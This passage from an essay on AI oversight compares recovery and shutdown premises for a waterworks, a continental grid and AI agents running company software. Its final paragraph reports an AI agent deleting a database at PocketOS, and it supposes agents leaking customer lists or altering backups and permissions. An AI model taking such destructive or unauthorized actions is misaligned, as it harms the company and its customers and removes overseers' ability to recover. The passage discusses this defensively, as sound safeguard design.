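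Mengesha expects companies to underinvest in such preparation, because everyone benefits from spare capacity but only its owner pays for it. One proposed remedy is a bond that a company forfeits if it doesn't act as promised. The registry is still a proposal, and filing a plan doesn't show that the plan works. The registry would be most useful to supplement tested fallbacks when a failure affects many operators at once.

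### Three test cases

The five premises hold to different degrees in a waterworks, a continental power grid and a company where AI agents run the software.

| Premise | Water works | Continental grid | AI agents running a company's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms can be listed | Yes | Yes | Lost data and outages, but not every leak or bad decision |
| Recovery has a clear boundary | Yes, mostly on one site | Only region by region | Only if the agents can't change backups or permissions |
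| Evidence is available | Yes, from live tests | For parts of the grid, not the whole | Yes, for restoring data |
| Someone independent can stop it | Possible, but rarely required | A regulator could remove the AI, but the grid must keep running | Seldom anyone outside the company |
| Worth the cost | Usually | Yes | Yes for data and essential services |

The water works is the most like a submarine. It has one owner and a short list of harms, and its reservoirs give people time to act. It usually lacks an independent person with the power to withdraw the AI, but the utility's board could appoint one without waiting for a law. Cost is a bigger obstacle at very small works. A works with five employees can't keep an extra person on every shift, so it may be better off with an AI that only gives advice.

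Operators can't black out a continental grid to test its recovery, but they can certify each region's ability to separate from the rest and restore its own supply without AI. Suppose there are 20 regions, each with a 95% chance of restarting successfully. If the grid could recover only when all 20 succeeded, its chance of recovery would be 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If each region could restart alone, about 19 would succeed on average, and they could then help any that failed. Perrow recommends this approach, though it requires regions to hold more reserves of their own.

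The grid could also outgrow its fallback if AI allows power lines to run closer to their limits and demand rises until conventional control can no longer handle it. To prevent this, the certificate would have to cap the load at what the grid could carry without AI, which would give up some of the benefit of using AI.

For AI agents that run a company's software, part of the recovery path is easier to test than anything in a physical plant, because the company can restore a backup to a spare computer every night. If an agent deletes a database, as happened to PocketOS, a tested backup that the agent can't access will restore the data. But no fallback can retrieve a customer list that an agent has sent to a stranger, so a certificate could cover the recovery of databases but not of leaked secrets. For actions that can't be undone, the company has to withhold the agent's access or have a person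 approve each one.
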